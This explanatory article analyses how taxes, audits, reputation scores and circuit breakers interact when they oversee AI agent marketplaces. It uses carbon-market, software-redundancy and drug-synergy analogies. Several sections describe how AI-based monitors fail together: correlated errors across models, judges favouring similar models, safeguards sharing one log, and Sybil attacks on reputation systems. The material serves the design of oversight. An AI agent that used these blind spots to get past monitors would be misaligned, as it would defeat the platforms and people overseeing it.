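# How taxes, audits, reputation systems and circuit breakers interact when applied to the same AI agents

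## What are the instruments, and how can they interact?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task in a loop of planning a step, acting with its tools and observing the outcome. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use that loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a chatbot in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study funded by the Australian government. Agents with different owners that trade, delegate work and exchange information on shared platforms form an agent ecosystem.

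Early versions of such ecosystems exist. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that competing AI companies are working on common protocols so that their agents can communicate. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Chainalysis on x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for online services. On one blockchain, Base, agents had made some 1,500 x402 payments by the middle of 2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of these payments were for less than ten cents, and no person approves each purchase. Most companies are more cautious. In the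 firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was rare, and agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits.

Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans often won't be able to oversee them in real time. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that guardrails must therefore be in place beforehand. Four oversight instruments recur in the proposals: taxes, audits, reputation systems and circuit breakers. Designers usually want several at once, and whether combining them protects better than using each alone depends on what each one acts on.

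### What each instrument acts on

A tax works by changing a price. An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties without compensation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the textbook diagram of externalities to AI, in which each additional unit of AI activity costs society more than it costs the supplier. The market therefore produces too much of it, and a corrective tax raises the price and lowers the quantity. This is called an externality tax, or Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. A transaction tax is cruder because it falls on every interaction, harmful or not.

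A small calculation shows the difference. It uses the baseline settings of SWARM, a simulated agent market that Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) built to compare such instruments in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. Under these settings, a good deal creates 2 units of surplus, while a bad deal loses 1 unit and does 2 units of harm to others. The two parties share the surplus or loss equally.

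- A deal with a 90% chance of being good has an expected surplus of 1.7, of which the initiating agent gets 0.85, and an expected harm of 0.2.
- A deal with a 60% chance has an expected surplus of 0.8, of which the initiator gets 0.4, and an expected harm of 0.8.

A flat fee of 0.4 on the initiator wipes out the gain from the doubtful deal, and it also takes nearly half the gain from the sound one. Charging the initiator half the expected harm wipes out the doubtful deal just as well and takes only 0.1 from the sound one. The catch is that someone has to estimate the expected harm of every deal, which a flat fee does not require. (The vocabulary is loose here. Aiersilan and Savitt call their flat tax "Pigouvian", but a separate setting, which makes agents bear a share of expected harm, is much closer to what Pigou had in mind.)

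An audit gathers information about an agent and leads to a penalty if the results are bad. SWARM audits each interaction with a fixed probability and fines the violations it detects. Deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit detects the violation and by the size of the fine. With a 10% audit rate, perfect detection and a fine of 5, the expected fine is 0.5 per violation. If audits detect only half of violations, it falls to 0.25. Some audits take place before an agent acts. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes adversarial tests for particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept fabricated information, and ties an agent's permissions to the results.

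A reputation system records an agent's past conduct, and others use the record to decide whether to deal with that agent. In the design of *AgentCity* (2026), an agent needs a minimum score to get work at all, and a better score earns a higher reward. Agents cannot buy, trade or transfer scores, and commercial success does not raise them directly. Scores reflect past conduct, however, and *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* objects that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. Designers can at least make old credit fade, as SWARM does by multiplying each score by a decay factor at the end of every period. Without new conduct to renew it, a score falls to 36% of its original value after twenty periods at a factor of 0.95, and to 4% at 0.85.

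Reputation also depends on stable identity. An owner who can register new agents cheaply can abandon a bad record or create many fake endorsers (a Sybil attack). A second problem is that AI systems give praise too much weight when they summarise feedback. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no deployed reputation system that dealt with both problems.

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts agents when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. SWARM's version freezes one agent for a set number of periods once its running harm score or its count of violations gets too high. Other versions pause a whole market. Halting agents across several platforms is harder. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can impose such a halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

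The instruments also act at different times. Reid and colleagues classify pricing and reputation as prevention controls, which work before a failure, and circuit breakers as recovery controls, which limit the damage once a failure is under way. They put audits in a separate group, assurance, which checks that the other controls work. This is one reason to expect an audit's value to depend heavily on the other controls in place.

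### A proposal to stack them

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, combines all four instruments in one design. It starts from the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. None would be general on its own, but they would pass tasks to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. If so, training each agent well is not enough, and someone has to govern the transactions between them.

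The paper, from December 2025, sets out four layers:

- Market design covers the rules, prices and access conditions of the platform.
- Baseline agent safety covers the standards that each agent must meet before entry and afterwards.
- Monitoring and oversight covers the people and software that look for new kinds of failure.
- Regulatory mechanisms cover liability, insurance, standards and international agreements.

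Each of these layers contains several measures, 27 in all, whereas a layer in the narrower sense is a single instrument in a stack. Taxes, circuit breakers and reputation systems are all part of market design. Auditing is spread more widely. The market has a tamper-proof ledger of transactions, independent overseers investigate incidents, and licensed private auditors certify compliance.

The paper's worked example of an externality tax is a data-ingestion fee. If many agents search a shared database and one agent fills it with near-duplicates, the other agents' searches become less accurate and more expensive. The platform would therefore compare each new entry with the existing verified ones and set a fee when it is submitted. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and very low for one that is new and verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes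 useful and that the fee therefore needs an estimate of information value for each type of problem. They also suggest a transaction tax, a micro-tax on interactions between agents, to discourage spam and brute-force negotiation. They say the transaction tax has risks and downsides but do not examine them in detail.

The circuit breakers come in tiers. A sudden rise in transaction frequency, or an unusual concentration of resources in one group, might first trigger higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents. The strongest tier pauses all non-essential activity until overseers have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. For high-consequence tasks, the agent also places a bond in escrow before taking the job. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool.

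The instruments in this design already interact. The lowest tier of the circuit breaker is in effect a tax triggered by a threshold. An agent that breaches trust can lose its credentials, have its stake frozen and have its whole transaction history opened to forensic review, so a reputation event can trigger both a halt and an audit. The design's success therefore depends largely on how well the instruments work together.

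Tomašev and colleagues write that the layered defences would be robust enough overall if the components' failure modes were "largely uncorrelated". They assume this without testing it. The paper contains no experiment or simulation, and they acknowledge in the conclusion that many of the measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice". The assumption is also questionable because several of the instruments would rely on the same ledger and identity directory, where one false record could cause errors in all of them.

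### Four ways a pair can turn out

Suppose harm in an agent ecosystem totals 100 units a month with no instrument in place. Instrument A alone reduces this to 60, and instrument B alone reduces it to 70. There are four possibilities when both are in force.

| Relation | Harm left under A and B | What the pair achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Less than 30 | Cuts more than the sum of the separate cuts (40 + 30 = 70) |
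| Overlapping | From 30 to just under 60 | Cuts more than A alone, but no more than the sum |
| Redundant | 60 | B adds nothing to what A achieves |
| Counterproductive | More than 60 | Leaves more harm than A alone |

In an agent market, two instruments can reinforce each other, one can make the other redundant, or one can undermine the other. If nobody sees an audit's findings and a reputation score is based on unverified praise, feeding the findings into the score might achieve more than the two did separately. A rate limit on rapid-fire requests is redundant if a tax has already made such requests unprofitable. A fine that depends on what owners report could be counterproductive if it leads them to stop reporting what the auditors need to know.

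For two unrelated instruments, the natural guess is that they overlap, leaving 42 units of harm. If A leaves 60% of harm in place and B leaves 70% of whatever reaches it, together they leave 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the original. The pair removes less than the sum of what each removes alone, because A leaves less harm for B to act on. Alone, B removes 30% of 100 units; behind A, it removes 30% of 60, which is 18. The 12-unit difference is harm that either instrument would have stopped on its own. Judged by harm alone, B is still worth having, because it lowers the total from 60 to 42.

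Pharmacologists use the same calculation for drug combinations and call it Bliss independence. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* explains it with two antiviral drugs that block 50% and 60% of their targets. The second drug blocks 60% of what the first one misses, so together they block 80%. Adding the two effects would give 110%, which is impossible. Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif (2017) make the same objection to addition in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, using two drugs that each kill 60% of cells.

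Two strong instruments may be unable to qualify as "reinforcing", however well they work together. If A cut harm by 60 units and B by 50, no combination could beat the sum. The independent prediction is a more useful yardstick for strong instruments, and pharmacologists who use the Bliss model apply it. In the earlier example, they would call any result below 42 units of remaining harm synergy and any result above it antagonism. A pair that left 35 units would be synergistic in their terms but only overlapping in the table's. A pair that left 50 would be antagonistic, although it would still beat A alone by 10 units.

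*The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a paper on antibiotics, uses the independent prediction only for drugs that act on different targets. For drugs with the same target, it uses Loewe additivity, which adds doses instead of multiplying effects. Oversight instruments seem to need a similar distinction. If two authorities each levy a 5% tax on the same transaction, the agent's owner faces a 10% tax, so the sensible prediction is the effect of a single 10% tax. A tax and an audit work in different ways, so independence is at least a reasonable starting assumption for them.

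Assuming that the instruments act independently may still be too generous. In *Implementing evidence-based road safety measures*, Elvik and Hoye (2022) show how much the combined effect depends on whether a strong measure weakens the others. They take three measures that would leave 90%, 80% and 70% of casualties if each were used alone. If the measures are independent, together they leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 of casualties, a reduction of about 50%. The "dominant" model raises that product to the power of 0.7, the share that the best measure leaves, and predicts a reduction of 38.1%. The more effective the best measure is, the smaller the exponent and the more the measures' combined effect is weakened. A more cautious version uses the exponent 0.7 × 0.8 and predicts a reduction of 31.9%, hardly better than the 30% from the best measure alone.

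For A and B, the dominant model gives 0.42 to the power of 0.6, or 0.594, so the pair would leave about 59 units of harm and B would be almost redundant. The exponent is an assumption that nobody has measured for AI agents, so 59 is no better a forecast than 42. But both numbers fit the same evidence about A and B individually, so a platform can't work out the combined effect of a tax and an audit from separate trials of each, however careful.

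### Cutting harm and being worth the cost

Every instrument discourages some useful activity along with the harmful kind, so a layer that reduces harm may still not be worth adding.

Suppose B blocks 25 units of useful trade, measured on the same scale as harm. On its own, B prevents 30 units of harm and is worth adopting. Behind A, it prevents only 18 more units if the two work independently, so it is not worth adding. An instrument's good record elsewhere therefore does not settle whether it belongs in a given stack. When two instruments overlap, it may be sensible to keep the weaker one and remove the other if the weaker one prevents nearly as much harm and blocks only a tenth as much trade.

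Aiersilan and Savitt track harm and welfare separately, which is why they could observe that strict settings cut welfare by more than 40% without improving safety. Their main measure of harm, which they call toxicity, is the average chance of harm among the deals that agents accept. A tax that eliminated half of all deals, good and bad alike, would halve total harm but leave this average unchanged. So an instrument may prevent some harm even if the toxicity rate stays the same. But an unchanged rate does suggest that the instrument did not separate good deals from bad ones, and a platform could get the same result by doing less business. The 100 units in the example above are a total, and the same pair of instruments could fall in a different row of the table if harm were reported as an average.

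The cost of safety checks can also lead to harm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They propose safety certificates that let certified agents charge more, but acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes capping the resources spent on governance at 5%, 8% or 12% of the value of all transactions, depending on how many governing institutions are operating. The cap covers the cost of running those institutions but not the value lost when deals never take place. Even so, it would be tight for agents that mostly make very small payments. A check that costs one cent takes more than 10% of any payment below ten cents, which exceeds the 5% and 8% caps even before a second layer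 is added.

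## When does a second safeguard catch what the first one misses?

Suppose a platform's audits miss 10% of harmful acts, and the platform adds a circuit breaker that also misses 10%. An act now escapes only if both miss it. The two 10% rates aren't enough to calculate how often that happens, because it also depends on how much their misses overlap.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose audits and a circuit breaker each miss 10% of harmful acts. If their misses are independent, the circuit breaker misses 10% of the acts the audits missed, so 1% of harmful acts escape both. If they miss exactly the same acts, 10% escape and the circuit breaker is redundant.

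The correlation coefficient r measures where a real pair falls between these extremes, with 0 for independence and 1 for identical misses. If each safeguard misses a share p of harmful acts, and both miss a share J, then r = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives J = p² + r × p(1 − p), which for p = 0.1 is

J = 0.01 + 0.09r.

At r = 0.5, 5.5% of harmful acts escape both safeguards, more than five times the share that would escape if the safeguards' misses were independent. The circuit breaker still catches 90% of all harmful acts, but only 45% of those that the audits missed. The correlation can also be slightly negative if each safeguard is strong where the other is weak. At r = −0.11, almost nothing escapes.

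A small shared flaw can make the failures of two safeguards highly correlated. Suppose the audits and the circuit breaker both read one transaction log, and the log omits 5% of harmful acts, so both miss those acts. If each also misses 5.3% of the logged harmful acts, independently of the other, each misses 10% of all harmful acts, and 5.3% of all harmful acts get past both. A third safeguard of the same quality, reading the same log, would lower this last figure to 5.0%. Adding more safeguards that rely on that log could not lower it below 5%.

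The more safeguards there are, the more the estimated chance of all of them failing depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

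### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system adopts the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested.

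Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

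Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and testing remove one-off mistakes and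 leave the common ones. If so, testing each safeguard thoroughly could reduce the number of misses but make the remaining ones more correlated.

The experiment tested only one problem, using short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Some of its supporters attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies.

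Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

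Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average group failed on 131 cases, compared with 387 for the average single program. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting was very good at overruling this outlier but much less effective against mistakes that many programs shared. The worst groups failed on 419 cases.

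A platform can measure the correlation between two safeguards' misses if misses are common enough. In a test with 1,000 known harmful acts and safeguards that each miss 10%, the expected number of joint misses is 10 if the misses are independent and 55 if their correlation is 0.5. But if each safeguard misses only one act in 100,000, independence implies one joint miss in ten billion acts, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. They also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak to make it an axiom.

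### Is duplication good for organisations?

In a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication among government agencies, which reformers often treat as waste. One of Landau's examples is a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau attributes the reliability of airliners to each being "a very redundant system".

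It matters in this example that the pilot did not rely on a second rudder of the same design. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that had three of every part in one system and crashed because a single vibration affected all three.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argues against duplication, using the example of guards at American nuclear facilities. Experts pressed for more guards after September 11, 2001, but Sagan argued that adding them might reduce security. One reason is common-cause failure, since a single insider secretly working for the attackers can defeat the other guards. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an insider, a force of 10 has a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 50 has nearly a 5% chance. Guards may also slack because they expect their colleagues to be watching, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

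When two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful acts, overlap between their misses cannot push the pair's miss rate above 10%. Adding the second safeguard is counterproductive only if it causes damage itself, makes people less careful with the first, or encourages more harmful acts. The table shows how large each of the last two reactions would need to be, on its own, to cancel the whole benefit of the second safeguard.

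| Correlation of misses | Harmful acts that escape both | Benefit is gone if each safeguard's miss rate rises from 10% to | Or if the number of harmful acts grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 32% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 23% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 17% | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 13% | 1.3 |

If two safeguards are independent, adding the second would backfire only if people became extremely careless, but at a correlation of 0.5, a fairly modest decline in care would be enough. Sagan's worries about behaviour therefore matter most where the safeguards are already alike.

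It is unclear how strong these reactions are in practice. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledges, and not that adding guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit. Bunn also added some harmful effects to Sagan's list, including damage to guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cited interviews as some evidence that these effects were occurring at certain American plants. Ghaffarzadegan (2007), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-cause failure. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is at a real site.

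Not all of this carries over to software. A circuit breaker works the same way whether or not an auditor is also checking the agent. But the people who set its threshold, pay for the audits and read the alerts might be less careful when they know there is another safeguard, and an owner might give an agent a larger budget because the platform has a circuit breaker.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

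If language models do much of the checking on an agent platform, its safeguards are more likely to fail together when different models tend to get the same cases wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, so it is not a value for r. A harmful act escapes whenever both models miss it, even if they miss it for different reasons.

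Their hiring simulation is closer to the problem of stacked safeguards. Each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the excess may not all be error, but applying to 20 firms still gave an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

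*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models had more overlap, even when they came from different developers. The paper also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to similar models, after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A reputation scorer might therefore favour agents that run on a model like its own.

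For recent models, the best estimate of r comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked models to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate. If two safeguards each missed 10% of harmful acts and their misses had this correlation, 6% of harmful acts would get past both.

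Using a model from a different company may not help much. Across six frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Combining frontier models with smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07.

The smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so it isn't obvious that one of them would make a better partner. For safeguards with unequal error rates p and q, the formula becomes

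J = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Two frontier models that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items. If one of them were instead paired with a small model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, both would be wrong on about 3.6%. On the study's safety dataset, where all the models did worse, the same calculation gives 21% for two frontier models and 14% for the mixed pair. These figures are rough because they combine averages from different groups of models, but they suggest that a much weaker checker can be more useful than a second frontier model if it makes different mistakes. However, a checker that is wrong a third of the time would also flag many harmless acts, and a platform that halted agents on every alarm would lose much of its legitimate trade.

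Other studies test panels of models that vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated the equivalent number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. With r at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel's majority vote or better. By contrast, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

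When each safeguard can act alone, a problem gets through only if all of them miss it, so majority voting is the wrong model. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the 51 may therefore be questions with no clear answer rather than errors the judges share.

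Difficulty explains part of the correlation elsewhere too. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for other frontier models, the average correlation between frontier models on the safety dataset fell from 0.42 to 0.19. If a harmful act escapes because it is hard for every checker to recognise, using a different model would help little, and the platform would do better to give its checkers more information about the act.

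The evidence is mixed on whether running one model twice with different instructions provides two separate safeguards. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap among small models on one dataset but a slight difference in the opposite direction on another.

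### Safeguards that share a model or a log

Suppose the auditor, the reputation scorer and the halt trigger all run on frontier models, each misses 10% of harmful acts, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.56. If the misses were independent, only 0.1% of harmful acts would escape all three. Pairwise correlations don't determine how many acts escape all three, but if the correlation comes from a blind spot all three share, about 5.9% would, barely fewer than the 6% that would escape any two.

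The agents may also share the blind spot. Tomašev and colleagues' design relies on failure modes being largely uncorrelated, but they also note that agents may be copies of a single base model, which they regard as an advantage for coordination. If the auditor is another copy, it may have the same mistaken idea of what counts as harm as the agent it audits.

Dung and Mai offer a way to look for such overlaps before there are any failures to count. They check each of seven techniques for making AI models safe against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. All three, for instance, work badly if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Having AI systems debate in front of a judge and altering a model's internal representations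 complement each other much better. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a model that generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not measured failures. It concerns the training of individual models, but the method suits oversight instruments just as well.

| Fault | Externality tax | Audit | Reputation score | Circuit breaker |
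|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log omits a harmful deal | No charge | No finding, unless the auditor has separate evidence | No loss of score | No effect on the running total |
| A shared model rates a harmful deal as harmless | Charge too low | Deal passes | Score may rise | No halt, unless the trigger is something simpler, such as trading volume |
| The identity directory lists the wrong owner | Wrong owner pays | Wrong owner faces the fine | Wrong record changes | Wrong agent stops |

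In the worst case, a single fault affects all four instruments. SWARM is already close to this, because one estimated score feeds several of its instruments. The exceptions in the table are therefore valuable. An auditor who asks the other party to a deal what happened does not depend on the platform's log, and a trigger based on trading volume does not depend on how a model classifies harm. Either might detect less on its own than a frontier model with the full log, but still catch more of what that model misses. Giving the auditor a different model but the same log would not reveal the deals that the log omits.

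## When does an added climate policy help, do nothing or raise emissions?

A second safeguard adds little if it misses the same harmful acts as the first. An added rule can also fail even when it stops exactly what it targets, because the same activity then grows somewhere else. Climate policy offers a long record of this, because many countries and states have added their own rules to a shared carbon market. It is also a fairly simple case, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

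### The waterbed effect

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies must hand in one permit for every ton they emit, and they can trade permits. The EU's Emissions Trading System works this way and covers power stations, industry and domestic flights in 30 countries.

Suppose the cap is 1,000 tons and one country closes a coal plant that emits 50. The plant's owner no longer needs its 50 permits, so the permit price falls until other companies buy them and emit 50 tons more. Total emissions are still 1,000 tons. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

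In the working paper *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2019, revised 2022), Perino, Ritz and van Benthem measure the effect as W, the share of the fall in permit demand that the lower price undoes. Under a fixed cap, W is 1 and the closure does not reduce total emissions. A carbon tax has no cap, so W is 0 and the whole cut remains.

Many carbon markets lie somewhere in between because the number of permits responds to the price. Suppose that when the price falls by €1, companies emit d more tons and the government issues s fewer permits. If a new rule cuts demand by one ton, the price has to fall by 1/(s + d) euros to balance the market again. Companies respond by emitting d/(s + d) more tons, so

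W = d / (s + d).

With a fixed cap, s is 0 and W is 1. If s equals d, W is 0.5. If the government sells any number of permits at a set price, W is 0 and the system works like a tax.

The joint market of California and Québec switches between these extremes. It has a price floor, a price ceiling and two steps in between at which the authorities offer extra permits. For a small policy, W is 0 when the market price is at one of these levels and 1 when it isn't. Perino and colleagues use an earlier estimate that the price has an 83% chance of being at one of the levels by 2030, which makes the expected W 0.17. The effect of a government's added rule on emissions there therefore depends partly on the permit price.

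The EU's second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, will have a cruder trigger when it opens in 2028. Ministers decided in October 2026 that its reserve can release 40 million extra permits, up from 20 million, when the price passes €45 a ton in 2020 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). A national insulation programme could therefore affect emissions a great deal if it kept the price just under €45, but much less if the price was far from that level.

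### Displacement, and the formula that combines the two

Emissions can also move before the permit price changes. If the Netherlands taxes its own power stations, Dutch electricity becomes more expensive, so Dutch consumers import more electricity and power stations abroad burn more fuel. Perino and colleagues call this form of displacement internal carbon leakage. They measure it with a second number, L, which is the emissions added elsewhere in the system divided by the emissions cut locally, at an unchanged permit price.

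The two effects follow one another:

1. A local rule cuts local emissions by some amount.
2. Emissions elsewhere rise by L times that amount, so demand for permits across the whole system falls by only (1 − L) times the local cut.
3. The permit price falls and undoes a share W of what is left.

The result is

change in total emissions = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × local change.

If a policy cuts local emissions by 100 tons, with L at 0.4 and W at 0.5, demand for permits falls by 60 tons and total emissions fall by 30 tons. The fall in total emissions, as a share of the local cut, is (1 − L)(1 − W), which is 0.3 here.

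When little of an emissions cut survives, it helps to know which factor is responsible. If W is 1, no local rule can cut total emissions, and the carbon market itself needs to change. If L is 1, only that rule has failed, and a different one might work. Some studies report only the combined result. For example, one model of New York's proposed carbon fee, within a carbon market of eleven northeastern states, gives a surviving share of 0.42, which Perino and colleagues could not split into the two factors.

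L depends mostly on how easily other producers can take over the business. For a rule that forces some producers to cut output, Perino and colleagues derive

L = relative dirtiness × m / (m + D/S).

Here m is the market share of the producers the rule doesn't cover, and relative dirtiness is their emissions per unit of output compared with the covered producers'. D and S are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by D% and the uncovered producers expand their output by S%.

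Suppose outsiders have 20% of the market and emit as much per unit as local producers. If D is 0.5 and S is 5, L is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. If outsiders find it harder to expand and S is 1, L falls to 29%. If S is 5 but outsiders emit twice as much per unit as local producers, L is 133%, and the rule raises total emissions.

A carbon price displaces less than an outright limit on output because producers can also respond by cleaning up their plants, which reduces local emissions without shifting business to competitors. In Perino and colleagues' example with dirty outsiders, a moderate ability to clean up lowers L from 133% to 60%.

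L can also be negative. When a government subsidises wind farms, the extra electricity replaces some coal and gas power on both sides of the border, so emissions fall abroad as well as at home. Perino and colleagues derive the same result for energy-efficiency programmes and for taxes on the consumption of carbon-intensive goods. Rules that reduce demand for an activity tend to shrink it elsewhere too, instead of pushing it elsewhere as supply restrictions tend to do.

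### What survives of European policies

Perino and colleagues combine estimates of L from various studies with a W of 0.21 for emissions cuts made in 2020 and 0.53 for cuts made in 2025. The 2020 column below gives their results, and the 2025 column uses the same formula.

| Policy | L | Share that survives, 2020 | Share that survives, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German renewable support | −0.50 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
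| Spanish renewable support | −0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Dutch flight tax | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| German coal phase-out | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Carbon price floor in several countries | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Dutch carbon price floor | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Price floor met by dirty imports (hypothetical) | 1.33 | −0.26 | −0.16 |

Suppose each policy cut local emissions by 100 tons in 2020. With German renewable support, power stations abroad cut another 50 tons, for a total of 150. The lower permit price then undoes 21% of that cut (the waterbed effect), leaving about 119 tons. With the Dutch price floor, emissions abroad rise by 85 tons, and the waterbed effect reduces the remaining 15-ton cut to about 12.

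With dirty imports, emissions abroad rise by 133 tons, so demand for permits rises by 33 tons. The waterbed effect now offsets part of this increase, because the higher permit price makes other companies cut about 7 tons, but total emissions still rise by 26 tons.

The estimates of L vary in quality. The German figure comes from a statistical analysis of power-market data that holds the permit price constant, and a separate government study estimated −0.54. The Dutch price floor figure is a model's forecast for 2030, in which emissions fall by 26 million tons in the Netherlands but by only 4 million across the EU. The flight tax figure is based on passenger numbers rather than emissions. While the Netherlands taxed flights in 2008 and 2009, Amsterdam's airport lost nearly two million passengers, and about a million more Dutch travellers flew from airports abroad. The only case in the table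 that backfires is hypothetical, so it shows only that backfiring is possible.

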